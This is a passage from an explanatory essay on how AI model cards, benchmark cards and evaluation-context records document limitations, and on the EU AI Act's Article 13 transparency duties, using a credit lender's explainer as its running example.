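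*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards. Among limitations sections with any content, 30.1 percent discussed limitations of the data and 27.2 percent discussed limitations of the model. Others contained general disclaimers, such as that the model is not intended for production, which don't help a lender judge whether an evaluation on salaried applicants applies to students. The sections on limitations and uses matter most for transfer, and Hugging Face's research with users found that they were the hardest to write.

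*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing that model cards also often omit evaluation procedures, and other research that found a significant gap between the performance that providers claim and what others measure independently.

Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 fields of documentation on each of 635 benchmarks and found that half of the benchmarks had three or fewer (10.7 percent). This figure partly reflects their sources, since only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching benchmark card for the software to read, and one of the empty fields, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the information. This objection applies less to their finding that 96.5 percent of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum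 length of the model's answers. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

To reduce the work, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model draft the factual fields from the paper, such as the metric's name and the type of data, and leave fields such as gaming risk to the authors. They also suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the checklists that conferences already use. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested automatic drafting of model cards. The drafting program left considerably more sections empty when it didn't have the model's paper. Automatic drafting can therefore save authors from copying information between documents, but it can't replace a missing evaluation.

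### Contexts that authors did not foresee

Even a conscientious author cannot list every future use. An engineer who tested the lender's rule last year might not have thought to list students under "out-of-scope uses". Reynolds accepts that any list of likely problems depends on what its authors know, and that people can fill in every field and still have poor evidence.

Some of the most useful entries require no foresight, because they only describe what the evaluator did. If the population field reads "everyone who applied in 2025", a lender that is about to accept students can see that the evaluation included few or none of them. Similarly, Epic's developers could have stated their own definition of sepsis precisely in the outcome field without predicting how Michigan's researchers would define it. A hospital that wanted an earlier warning could then have seen the mismatch before buying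 the model.

Evaluators can also help with unforeseen uses by publishing results case by case, or at least by group, so that readers can reweight them for their own mix of cases. Averages can hide changes in individual scores as well as differences between groups. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions changed by an average of 6.8 percentage points, but gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the average score changed by only 0.7 points. Someone whose cases resembled the questions where scores fell could not have learned about the drop from the average.

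Nobody has shown that any of these forms leads to better decisions. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were generally positive about the cards, and one praised the time they save. But people can like information that does not improve their decisions, as the experiments with explanations showed. Reuel and colleagues still plan a systematic study of how people use the cards. Gipiškis and Kurasova offer arguments and a completed example. Reynolds proposes comparing the decisions of evaluators who use the audit with those of evaluators who don't, but has not done so. One such test would give two groups of buyers the same offline scores, give only one group a record of context, and count how often each group picks an explainer that later fails.

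Evaluators might also use the record to make weak evidence look better. Reynolds warns that an evaluator can make a failed claim pass by narrowing it. If a lender's explainer does badly overall, a vendor could search the results for a group on which it did well and call that group the intended population. Committing to the claim before the final test makes this harder, which is the main reason to write the declaration early.

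### What European law will require

In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI systems will soon have a legal duty to state what their systems are for. Article 13 of the AI Act requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy, capabilities and limitations. The lender's model would be high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

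The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states, including in its instructions and its promotional and sales materials. A vendor that advertises a model for student loans would therefore find it hard to exclude students from that purpose through the manual alone.

Several clauses of Article 13 also concern explanations. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, notes that explainers can help providers supply the information needed to interpret a system's output. But Article 13 doesn't prescribe an explainer or a minimum faithfulness score, so a provider could comply using an explainer that nobody has tested on the deployer's population.

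These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies need, and the European Commission proposed a delay. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

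Stating an evaluation's limits also doesn't establish how well the explanations work outside them. If a vendor's instructions say it tested the model and its explanations only on salaried applicants, the lender knows it has no evidence about students, but not whether the explanations are worse for them. To find out, the lender has to compute faithfulness on students' applications, wait to see which students repay, and test whether the explanations improve its officers' decisions about them.
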